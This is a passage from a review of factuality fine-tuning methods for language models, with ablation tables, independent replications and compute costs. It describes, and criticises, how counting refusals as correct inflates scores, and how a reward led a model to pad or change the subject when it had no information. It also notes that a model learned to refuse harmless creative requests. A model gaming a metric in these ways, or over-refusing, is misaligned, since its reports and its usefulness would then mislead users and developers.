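Most developers will also train on helpfulness preferences, which add false claims of their own. Lin and colleagues therefore compared four models that all had helpfulness pairs:

| Remedy, in addition to helpfulness pairs | Biographies | AlpacaEval, factual | FAVA | Win rate |
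|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 50.0% |
| Factuality pairs | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 | 51.7% |
| Matched demonstrations | 46.3 | 43.9 | 55.0 | 50.4% |
| Both (the full FLAME method) | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 51.2% |

The win rates are too close to separate. Subtracting the first row from the others gives each remedy's contribution to the FActScore:

| Gain over neither remedy | Biographies | AlpacaEval, factual | FAVA |
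|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality pairs alone | +2.6 | +3.4 | +3.5 |
| Matched demonstrations alone | +4.0 | +2.3 | +2.1 |
| Sum of the two | +6.6 | +5.7 | +5.6 |
| Both, as measured | +5.6 | +7.1 | +6.0 |

If *F* is the FActScore, the interaction between the remedies is

I = F(both) − F(pairs) − F(demonstrations) + F(neither),

which is zero when the gains simply add up. It comes to −1.0 on biographies, +1.4 on the factual AlpacaEval prompts and +0.4 on FAVA, or about +0.3 on average. The remedies therefore seem to add up almost exactly, and neither makes the other redundant. But Lin and colleagues give no margins of error, and the test sets have only 141 to 241 prompts, so an interaction of a point or two in either direction would be hard to detect.

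The numbers of claims give a less tidy picture:

| Correct / false claims per answer | Biographies | AlpacaEval, factual | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 26.8 |
| Factuality pairs | 23.7 / 30.3 | 23.1 / 28.7 | 27.1 / 23.3 |
| Matched demonstrations | 24.0 / 28.7 | 21.6 / 28.8 | 25.4 / 22.0 |
| Both | 25.9 / 28.5 | 24.1 / 25.5 | 29.0 / 22.2 |

Once the demonstrations matched the model's knowledge, adding factuality pairs removed almost no false claims from biographies and none from the FAVA answers. Scores on both rose because the model made more correct claims. Adding the pairs removed a substantial number of false claims only on the factual AlpacaEval prompts. A developer who mainly wants fewer false statements, and doesn't mind slightly less information, would get most of the benefit on biographies and FAVA from matched demonstrations alone.

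On biographies, helpfulness training added more false claims than the two remedies removed. The full FLAME model made 28.5 false claims per biography, compared with 26.8 for the model that had only imitated human answers, although the FLAME model also made about five more correct claims.

The remedies plausibly complement each other. Matching keeps the model from learning to guess, but the pretrained model already makes 13.5 false claims per biography, and training it on its own unfiltered answers provides no training signal to reduce that number. Preference pairs can also target the fabrications that the model would have produced anyway. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Memory Alignment*, another version of the PKUE paper, that SFT only pushes the model toward the target answer, whereas DPO also pushes it away from a wrong one.

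Lin and colleagues never trained the matched-demonstration model further on factuality pairs alone, so their results can't show how accurate the model would be with both remedies and no helpfulness pairs.

### Four ways to match the demonstrations

FLAME's method of matching is the simplest, and newer ones may work better. Becker and colleagues compared four on Qwen3 4B, using the same 3,468 Open Assistant instructions and the same training settings. The methods differ mainly in which answer they start from and how they decide what to remove:

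| Method | Starting answer | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The pretrained model's own, for fact-seeking prompts | None |
| UNITcut (Wu and colleagues) | Human | Those to which the model assigns a low probability in context |
| Evidence Rewrite | The pretrained model's own, for fact-seeking prompts | Those that Wikipedia doesn't support |
| Recall Rewrite | Human | Those the model can't consistently recall |

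Evidence Rewrite adds a fact-checking step to FLAME. The pretrained model drafts an answer and then expands it, because removing unsupported claims will shorten it. GPT-4o-mini splits the expanded draft into claims, checks each against five Wikipedia passages, and writes a new answer from the supported claims. Without the expansion step, the trained model's answers on WildHalu contained about a fifth fewer supported claims.

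UNITcut and Recall Rewrite are both meant to measure the model's knowledge. UNITcut's probabilities take little compute but depend on the wording and on where the claim appears. Recall Rewrite uses the five-question test that Becker and colleagues applied to the Open Assistant answers. The test requires confirming answers to at least two questions, in case the wording of one reveals its answer. It allows contradicting answers to up to two, because some questions are so vague that a correct answer can look like a contradiction.

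Even so, the test makes mistakes. One human answer correctly said that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. All five questions about this claim asked for both the city and the year. The model gave the right year in nine of ten answers but named the wrong city on three questions, so Recall Rewrite removed the claim. It kept a nearly identical claim about the capital's move from Kraków to Warsaw because the questions about that claim included Kraków. Of the 8,199 claims it removed for Qwen3 4B, 19% had no contradicting answers.

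These are the results on 500 WildHalu entities and 500 biographies. Precision covers all the answers together, leaving out refusals and claims the fact-checker couldn't settle. The last column averages the scores on four tests of coding, school mathematics, instruction-following and resistance to common misconceptions.

| Training data for Qwen3 4B | WildHalu: precision / supported claims / refusals | Biographies: precision / supported claims / refusals | General skills |
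|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 76.6% / 8,059 / 2 | 36.0% / 5,061 / 4 | 69.8 |
| FLAME | 73.0% / 7,882 / 6 | 34.0% / 5,066 / 6 | 69.4 |
| UNITcut | 81.2% / 8,111 / 0 | 45.1% / 5,043 / 3 | 68.5 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% / 7,842 / 1 | 42.3% / 3,663 / 6 | 68.2 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% / 6,157 / 55 | 56.2% / 2,561 / 252 | 68.9 |

Training on FLAME's demonstrations gave slightly lower precision than training on human answers, although the demonstrations had helped the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Model size may explain the difference, because a small pretrained model knows less and its own answers contain more fabrications for it to copy. Evidence Rewrite removes those fabrications and scores 7 to 8 points higher than FLAME.

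UNITcut has the best balance for a developer who wants the model to keep answering. It kept almost all the supported claims on both test sets. Based on the published figures, it cut false claims by about a quarter on WildHalu and a third on biographies. Recall Rewrite cut them by about half on WildHalu and more than three-quarters on biographies, but it also lost a quarter of the supported claims on WildHalu and half of those on biographies.

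Checking claims against the model's knowledge may work better than checking them against outside evidence. Becker and colleagues' results can't settle this, because Evidence Rewrite and Recall Rewrite differ in their starting answers as well as in how they check claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) provides a closer comparison because it applies both kinds of filter to answers the model wrote itself. Filtering by the model's knowledge often led to greater gains on new subjects, even though the resulting training answers were less accurate. This may be because it removes lucky guesses, which a fact-checker would keep.

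General skills changed little, with the four methods scoring 0.4 to 1.6 points below human answers on average. Recall Rewrite's 3-point drop on IFEval, the test of instruction-following, came entirely from the model refusing 30 of the 541 prompts. Most of these were requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing, which require hardly any factual knowledge. The model's training data included refusals of requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!", so it probably learned to refuse similar ones. Unlike Lin and colleagues, Becker and colleagues didn't have a judge compare whole answers, so they may have missed other losses in helpfulness.

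### What happens when refusals count as correct

Becker and colleagues also report a version of FActScore that gives every refusal 100%. If a model refuses a share *r* of the prompts and its other answers have an average precision of *q*, its score is

score = r + (1 − r) q.

A model that refuses everything scores 100%. A model whose biographies are 34% accurate could raise its score to 67% by refusing half the requests at random, without becoming any better at separating the requests it can answer accurately from those it can't.

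Recall Rewrite refused 50.4% of the biographies and scored 76.4%, so the ones it did write averaged about 52%. The formula also gives an estimate of the score under the two other conventions described earlier, which leave refusals out or count them as zero.

| Biographies, Qwen3 4B | Refusals count as 100% | Refusals left out | Refusals count as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 34.1% | 33.6% | 33.3% |
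| FLAME | 33.4% | 32.6% | 32.2% |
| UNITcut | 43.1% | 42.8% | 42.5% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 39.9% | 39.2% | 38.7% |
| Recall Rewrite | 76.4% | 52.4% | 26.0% |

Recall Rewrite is far ahead under the first convention and last under the third. Leaving refusals out still favors it, because a model that refuses the hardest requests is graded only on easier ones. The fairest test of its writing uses the 248 people for whom both it and the model trained on human answers wrote a biography. In those biographies, 56% of Recall Rewrite's claims were true, compared with 49% for the other model. This comparison reduces its lead on biographies from 42 points to about 8.

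Refusing also accounts for most of the drop in false claims on biographies. By the same kind of estimate, Recall Rewrite led to about 7,000 fewer false claims than training on human answers, and roughly 5,100 of those would have been in biographies the model refused to write. On WildHalu, where it refused much less, about two-thirds of the reduction came from more careful answers.

Most of the refusals to write biographies were justified. For 224 of the 252 people, including Maja Jager, fewer than 40% of the claims by the model trained on human answers were true. The refusals on WildHalu were less well chosen. Eight of the 55 were about subjects that the model trained on human answers had described with at least 70% accuracy. One was Lovenox, a drug for preventing blood clots, and all 21 of that model's claims about it were correct.

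UnknownBench, a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, shows the same trade-off. In the part that replaces words in real questions with invented concepts, Recall Rewrite raised the share of unanswerable questions the model refused from 51% to 79%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions the model refused from 24% to about 47%.

A developer can control how often the model refuses by limiting the number of refusals in the demonstrations. Becker and colleagues retrained the model with the same rewritten answers but only 100 refusals instead of 302. It then declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and precision fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. That was slightly below UNITcut's precision, and the model also made about 40% fewer supported claims than UNITcut. So Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies depends heavily on the refusals in its demonstrations. A stricter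 test for known claims raised precision to almost 50% with about the same number of refusals.

### How matched demonstrations compare with full training

None of these four methods includes preference training, so Becker and colleagues also looked at OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training: SFT, then DPO, then online reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. The DPO and reinforcement learning stages weren't aimed at factuality alone, so they don't test factuality preference optimization directly, but they show how a broader training process affects fabrication. For comparison, Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained OLMo model, once on the human Open Assistant answers and once on the Recall Rewrite versions.

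| OLMo 3 7B | WildHalu: precision / supported claims / refusals | Biographies: precision / supported claims / refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 77.9% / 6,939 / 7 | 30.7% / 4,638 / 9 |
| Official, after DPO | 76.6% / 7,566 / 25 | 45.7% / 5,230 / 200 |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 78.5% / 7,235 / 29 | 51.8% / 4,860 / 229 |
| SFT on human answers | 77.9% / 7,830 / 6 | 37.3% / 5,347 / 3 |
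| SFT on Recall Rewrite | 82.7% / 6,730 / 40 | 47.3% / 3,730 / 120 |

On WildHalu, the later training stages barely changed precision, and Recall Rewrite was more precise than all three official versions with a similar number of supported claims. On biographies, the final official version was more precise than Recall Rewrite and made 30% more supported claims, but it also refused nearly twice as many requests. Ordinary training had evidently taught this version to decline requests about unfamiliar people and write more about familiar ones.

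Refusals also raised the DPO version's score. Its biographies were slightly less precise than Recall Rewrite's, at 45.7% against 47.3%, but it refused 80 more requests. As a result, it scored 66.3% when refusals were counted as correct, compared with 56.6% for Recall Rewrite.

Becker and colleagues conclude that matching the demonstrations can help about as much as additional training stages. That seems right for this model, but the official versions learned from different and broader data. The official Qwen3 4B, which had also gone through its developer's full training, did better than Recall Rewrite on both test sets. It had slightly higher precision and many more supported claims (6,100 in biographies, against 2,561), and it averaged 80.7 on general skills, against 68.9. Matching is therefore a poor substitute for the rest of a training process, though adding it to that process might still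 help.

No newer study seems to have tested that with factuality preferences. Becker and colleagues say it remains open whether gains from Recall Rewrite would add to gains from factuality-oriented reinforcement learning. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME in October 2026, but at the preference stage they trained only models with both remedies or with neither, so they couldn't separate the two contributions. Lin and colleagues' four models from 2024 are still the only ones that allow this separation, and they were trained using the matching method that later failed on a smaller model.

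### Labor and compute

Neither remedy requires people to label anything beyond the original demonstrations. Lin and colleagues trained on 64 A100 GPUs, and each SFT run took about one hour and each DPO run about four. Amatya and colleagues trained a model of the same size on two H200 GPUs, and each SFT step took about 260 seconds and each DPO step 500 seconds. At that speed, 500 SFT steps would take about 36 hours and 500 DPO steps about 69 hours.

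To match the demonstrations, FLAME samples about 10,000 answers from the pretrained model and runs SFT twice, because an ordinarily fine-tuned model has to classify the instructions first. Factuality pairs take more work if a developer adds a preference stage just for them. Sampling four answers to each of 20,000 instructions gives 80,000 answers, and the number of pairs Lin and colleagues obtained with their summed score implies that they fact-checked at least 25,000 of them. But a developer who already trains on helpfulness preferences can use the same answers and the same DPO run for both, so the fact-checking is the only extra work.

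Recall Rewrite shifts most of the work to preparing the data. Training took a single A100, but testing the 39,853 factual claims in the demonstrations required sampling almost 400,000 short answers from the pretrained model. Becker and colleagues paid $44 to use the stronger model, including $28 for writing questions. The questions depend on the human answers, not the model being tested, so a developer could reuse them for the next pretrained model. Checking the new model's answers and rewriting the demonstrations would then cost about $14, a third of the original price.

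The rewriting would also benefit from some human review. In 114 of the 302 cases where the stronger model replaced an answer with a refusal, Recall Rewrite had removed at most a quarter of the factual claims, and in 7 it had removed none. Becker and colleagues suggest never refusing when every claim has passed the test, which would prevent the clearest mistakes.

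## Whether the published gains hold up when others repeat them

For almost every gain described so far, the team that invented the method also measured the gain and chose the model and fact-checker. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to rebuild several of these methods and compare them on equal terms. They covered FLAME, FactAlign, Chen and colleagues' online training, Ren and colleagues' KnowRL, and *FAITH* (2026), which trains a model on short questions and tells it in each prompt whether it is likely to know the answer. None of the five fully matched its published results.

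### FLAME at its original size

FLAME got the most expensive test. Amatya and colleagues retrained four versions of Llama 2 70B, with these FActScores and win rates against the second model:

| Llama 2 70B, rebuilt | Biographies | AlpacaEval, factual | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 53.9 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 26.1% |
| SFT on human answers, then helpfulness pairs | 51.6 | 43.7 | 51.5 | 50.0% |
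| SFT on knowledge-matched demonstrations | 54.6 | 45.5 | 54.2 | 19.3% |
| Full FLAME | 54.2 | 46.2 | 50.9 | 37.7% |

They count FLAME's accuracy claim as reproduced because its biography score of 54.2 is above the published 47.9. That is too generous. Ordinary SFT on human answers also scored 9 points above its published figure, so the whole scale has shifted. Gains within each study are a fairer comparison:

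| Gain in FActScore | Biographies | AlpacaEval, factual | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched demonstrations over human answers, published | +4.8 | +2.8 | −0.2 |
| Matched demonstrations over human answers, rebuilt | +0.7 | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| Full FLAME over human answers and helpfulness pairs, published | +5.6 | +7.1 | +6.0 |
| Full FLAME over human answers and helpfulness pairs, rebuilt | +2.6 | +2.5 | −0.6 |

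In Amatya and colleagues' experiments, changing the demonstrations gained only 0.7 points on biographies before preference training, which could easily be chance with 183 prompts. This weakens the case for FLAME's way of matching demonstrations, which had already failed on Becker and colleagues' smaller model. The small gain may also mean that SFT had reduced accuracy less than in Lin and colleagues' experiments, where SFT on human answers lowered the pretrained model's biography score by 8.4 points. Amatya and colleagues didn't score the pretrained model, so we can't tell how much their own SFT reduced accuracy.

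Most of FLAME's remaining advantage on biographies appeared during preference training. Helpfulness pairs lowered the ordinary model's score by 2.3 points, close to the published 2.4, while training on both helpfulness and factuality pairs lowered the matched model's score by only 0.4. This 1.9-point difference is about three-quarters of the 2.6-point advantage, whereas in the original study the preference stage accounted for 0.8 of 5.6 points. In the rebuilt models, therefore, the factuality pairs account for more of the advantage and the demonstrations for less, though neither helped on FAVA.

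The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness held up less well. FLAME's win rate in the replication was 37.7%, or 38.6% after correcting for length, compared with the published 51.2%. With 805 prompts, chance can't explain a gap this large.

The factuality pairs don't seem to be the main cause of the deficit, because most of it was there before the model was trained on them. Matched demonstrations alone cut the win rate from 26.1% to 19.3%, although in the original study they raised it slightly. The matched model's odds of winning were about a third lower than the ordinary model's before preference training and about 40% lower afterwards.

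Lin and colleagues released neither their code nor their reward models, so Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes:

- **Helpfulness scores.** The rebuilt SFT model graded the answers, much as in the original procedure.
- **Factuality scores.** They recovered an older Llama-based fact-checker, and used an open search tool to find evidence for general instructions.
- **Win rates.** GPT-4 Turbo replaced an earlier version that OpenAI had retired.

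Amatya and colleagues' matched demonstrations also left out the grading examples that Lin and colleagues had mixed into SFT. Any of these changes might have affected helpfulness, and Amatya and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause from a single training run.

### FactAlign with and without general preferences

Huang and Chen released their trained version of Llama 3 8B, so others could test it without retraining. On 190 prompts, it scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it started from (confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2), compared with a published gain of 7.3. With Wikipedia as the evidence instead of web search, the gain was 3.1.

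The released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones, while the total number of claims hardly changed. This is the study's clearest confirmation of the published gains, because the model became more accurate without writing less.

Amatya and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for three rounds with FactAlign but left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in, and F1@100 fell from 42.8 to 40.1. Huang and Chen had reported a small loss without that data, so this result supports their warning about omitting it but doesn't test their full method.

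The loss may have a different cause, though. Huang and Chen blamed repetitive answers, but in the retrained model, the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. Its answers made more claims in fewer words, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

### A tenth of the online training

Chen and colleagues trained a whole model for about 3,700 steps. Amatya and colleagues had the resources for only 400 steps, and trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen original model. Both teams started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored the answers with VeriScore.

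| Before → after training | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Biographies, supported claims | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| AlpacaEval, factual: precision | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| AlpacaEval, factual: supported claims | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

The average reward rose only from 0.704 over the first 80 steps to 0.718 over the last 80. The model had hardly begun to learn the rewarded behavior, so its small gains are weak evidence about the full method. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge this, and before scoring the answers they had predicted a gain far below the published one. They also kept the original learning rate, although adapters usually need a higher one than full training does. This may have further reduced the effective amount of training.

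In the table, the same untrained model scored 25.9% on biographies in one study and 35.8% in the other, a difference larger than many published gains.

### How much of FAITH's gain comes from looking things up

In the last stage of *FAITH*, the model answers the question again using its first answer and retrieved passages. Amatya and colleagues left this stage out because they didn't have its training data in time. In their replication, the earlier stages raised precision by an average of 0.3 points on questions the method classified as known to the model. The published gains were 1.2 points for the same stages and about 10 for the complete system. Most of the published improvement therefore depends on consulting documents rather than on training the model to answer well from memory.

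The rebuilt model also almost never declined to answer, even though the method classified 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the dataset.

### Five methods on the same model

Amatya and colleagues compared the five methods by applying each to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each method kept its own training data and SFT stage, which was followed by preference training or reinforcement learning with an adapter. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 817 TruthfulQA questions, 495 biographies and 253 fact-seeking instructions from AlpacaEval. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore graded the long ones.

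| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SimpleQA: correct / declined | TruthfulQA: correct | Biographies: precision / supported claims | AlpacaEval, factual: precision / supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.4% / 81.2% | 41.6% | 35.1% / 12.0 | 61.8% / 19.9 |
| FLAME | 3.2% / 85.1% | 42.4% | 33.8% / 10.6 | 62.1% / 18.2 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% / 81.3% | 43.5% | 34.3% / 11.7 | 59.8% / 18.1 |
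| KnowRL | 3.2% / 82.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% / 11.3 | 58.2% / 20.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | 5.2% / 41.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% / 10.1 | 62.4% / 17.6 |
| *FAITH* | 4.9% / 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.4% / 0.4 | 10.1% / 0.1 |

None of the gains in the table is statistically significant. Two significant gains appeared only after the researchers removed claims irrelevant to the question. One was in the precision of the FAITH model's biographies, which averaged three words in length. The other was a 1.7-point gain in F1@20 for Chen and colleagues' method on biographies, which was no longer significant when the target number of claims rose from 20 to 23. Several losses were significant, including KnowRL's 7-point drop in precision on biographies.

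Accuracy on short questions does not change when a model replaces a wrong answer with a refusal, so it misses part of what these methods are for. The percentages above imply that the original model gave 154 wrong answers on SimpleQA, while the FLAME model gave 117 and about as many correct answers as the original. The rebuilt version of Chen and colleagues' online method raised the number of wrong answers to 534. By this measure, FLAME helped somewhat, and the rebuilt method made fabrication much worse.

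Both changes were already present after SFT. The preference training or reinforcement learning that followed changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points. On long answers it changed precision and F1@K by less than 3 points, and none of these differences was significant. Amatya and colleagues suggest that SFT sets the length and format of the answers, which leaves the later stage little room to change the scores. In FAITH, for example, SFT on one-phrase answers cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and reinforcement learning did not change that length.

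### True claims that don't answer the question

For every training method except FAITH, whose answers were too short to include, about two-fifths of the long answers contained at least one true but irrelevant claim. When the researchers used a language model to remove such claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the AlpacaEval prompts. Their human audit suggests that the filter also removed many relevant claims, so these drops are upper limits.

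The untrained model's answers had the same problem, so factuality training didn't create it. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the filter removed 20% of the untrained model's supported claims and 25% of those from the model trained with Chen and colleagues' method. On biographies, it removed 12% and 11%. After so little training, the model padded its answers only slightly more, if at all.

However, the reward encourages padding. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the life of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead, and that answer scored 0.67.

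Both answers come from a first run that left out the relevance term, but a second run that included it gave similar results. An answer that stopped after "I have no information about him" would have scored nothing on the factual part, because it contains no claims to support. A model without information about the person therefore scores higher by guessing or changing the subject.

### How much the common benchmark can show

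Results on the common benchmark make it seem less likely that a developer can apply one of these methods to a finished chat model with few resources and get a clear improvement. They are much weaker evidence of what the methods achieve when fully applied.

The five methods together took only about 140 GPU-hours of training, which the 72 processors in Chen and colleagues' original setup would supply in about two hours. The researchers scored every model's answers with every method's reward, and the FLAME model scored lower on FLAME's own reward than the model it started from. If training hasn't raised the reward, the benchmark can't show whether a higher reward would have made the answers more accurate.

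The comparison also put FLAME at a disadvantage, because FLAME is designed to train a model on demonstrations that match its knowledge. Amatya and colleagues reused the demonstrations from their 70-billion-parameter experiment, so the smaller Llama 3.1 model learned from answers by Llama 2 70B and by people, which did not match its knowledge. The result is therefore not evidence against knowledge-matched demonstrations.

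The starting model also left little fabrication to remove on short questions. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to follow instructions and decline some questions, and it declined 81% of SimpleQA before any of this work began. This doesn't explain the results on biographies, where the model still made about 16 unsupported claims per answer.

Each method had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. Chaduvula and colleagues did repeat theirs, training Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with three random seeds. The share of fabricated answers was 29.2% with their method and 41.3% with ordinary DPO, with standard errors below 1 point. At least in that setting, the 12-point difference was far larger than the variation between runs. But the same team ran all three, so the repetition rules out luck but doesn't test whether outsiders could get the same result.

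Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about discrepancies between the papers and the released material. Only the FAITH team had replied by publication. It supplied the missing data for the last stage and confirmed that it had lost the settings for Llama 3.

### What competing teams found

Researchers who propose a new method often retrain older ones for comparison. They have little reason to make the older methods look good, so any gains those methods show in these comparisons are fairly credible.

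Gu and colleagues trained FactTune on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model used in the common benchmark. The model's FActScore on biographies rose from 30.3% to 38.0%. False claims fell from 31.6 to 24.0 per answer, while correct claims fell only from 16.8 to 15.9. Preference pairs can therefore reduce fabrication in this model even after Meta's training.

The models that Chen, Asai and colleagues trained for comparison with their binary reward largely follow Chen and colleagues' recipe. These are the average shares of false claims on biographies and WildHalu for two sizes of Qwen3, with AlpacaEval scores for helpfulness:

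| Training | Qwen3 8B: false claims | Qwen3 8B: AlpacaEval | Qwen3 4B: false claims | Qwen3 4B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7% | 66.2% | 41.7% |
| SFT on its own best answers | 60.9% | 55.7% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.0% | 58.7% | 39.6% |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2% | 46.9% | 38.4% |

With longer training, the large gain in precision from online training recurs. SFT, however, added only 1 to 2.4 points here, compared with 11 for Chen and colleagues, possibly because their SFT also taught an ordinary chat model to reason before answering, which Qwen3 already did.

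Online training made both Qwen models less helpful, although the 4-billion-parameter model lost only about 3 points. This reward seems to have lacked a relevance term, so Chen and colleagues' claim that the full reward avoids the loss has yet to be tested independently at full length.

Not every repetition succeeded, since the VeriScore reward helped Llama 3.1 8B but not these two Qwen models in *Only Say What You Know*.

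The largest gap in replication affects developers who want to keep expert demonstrations. Amatya and colleagues didn't rebuild the models that Lin and colleagues had trained on human answers and then on factuality pairs, so only one team's experiments still support the gains on biographies and the finding that adding these pairs doesn't reduce helpfulness.
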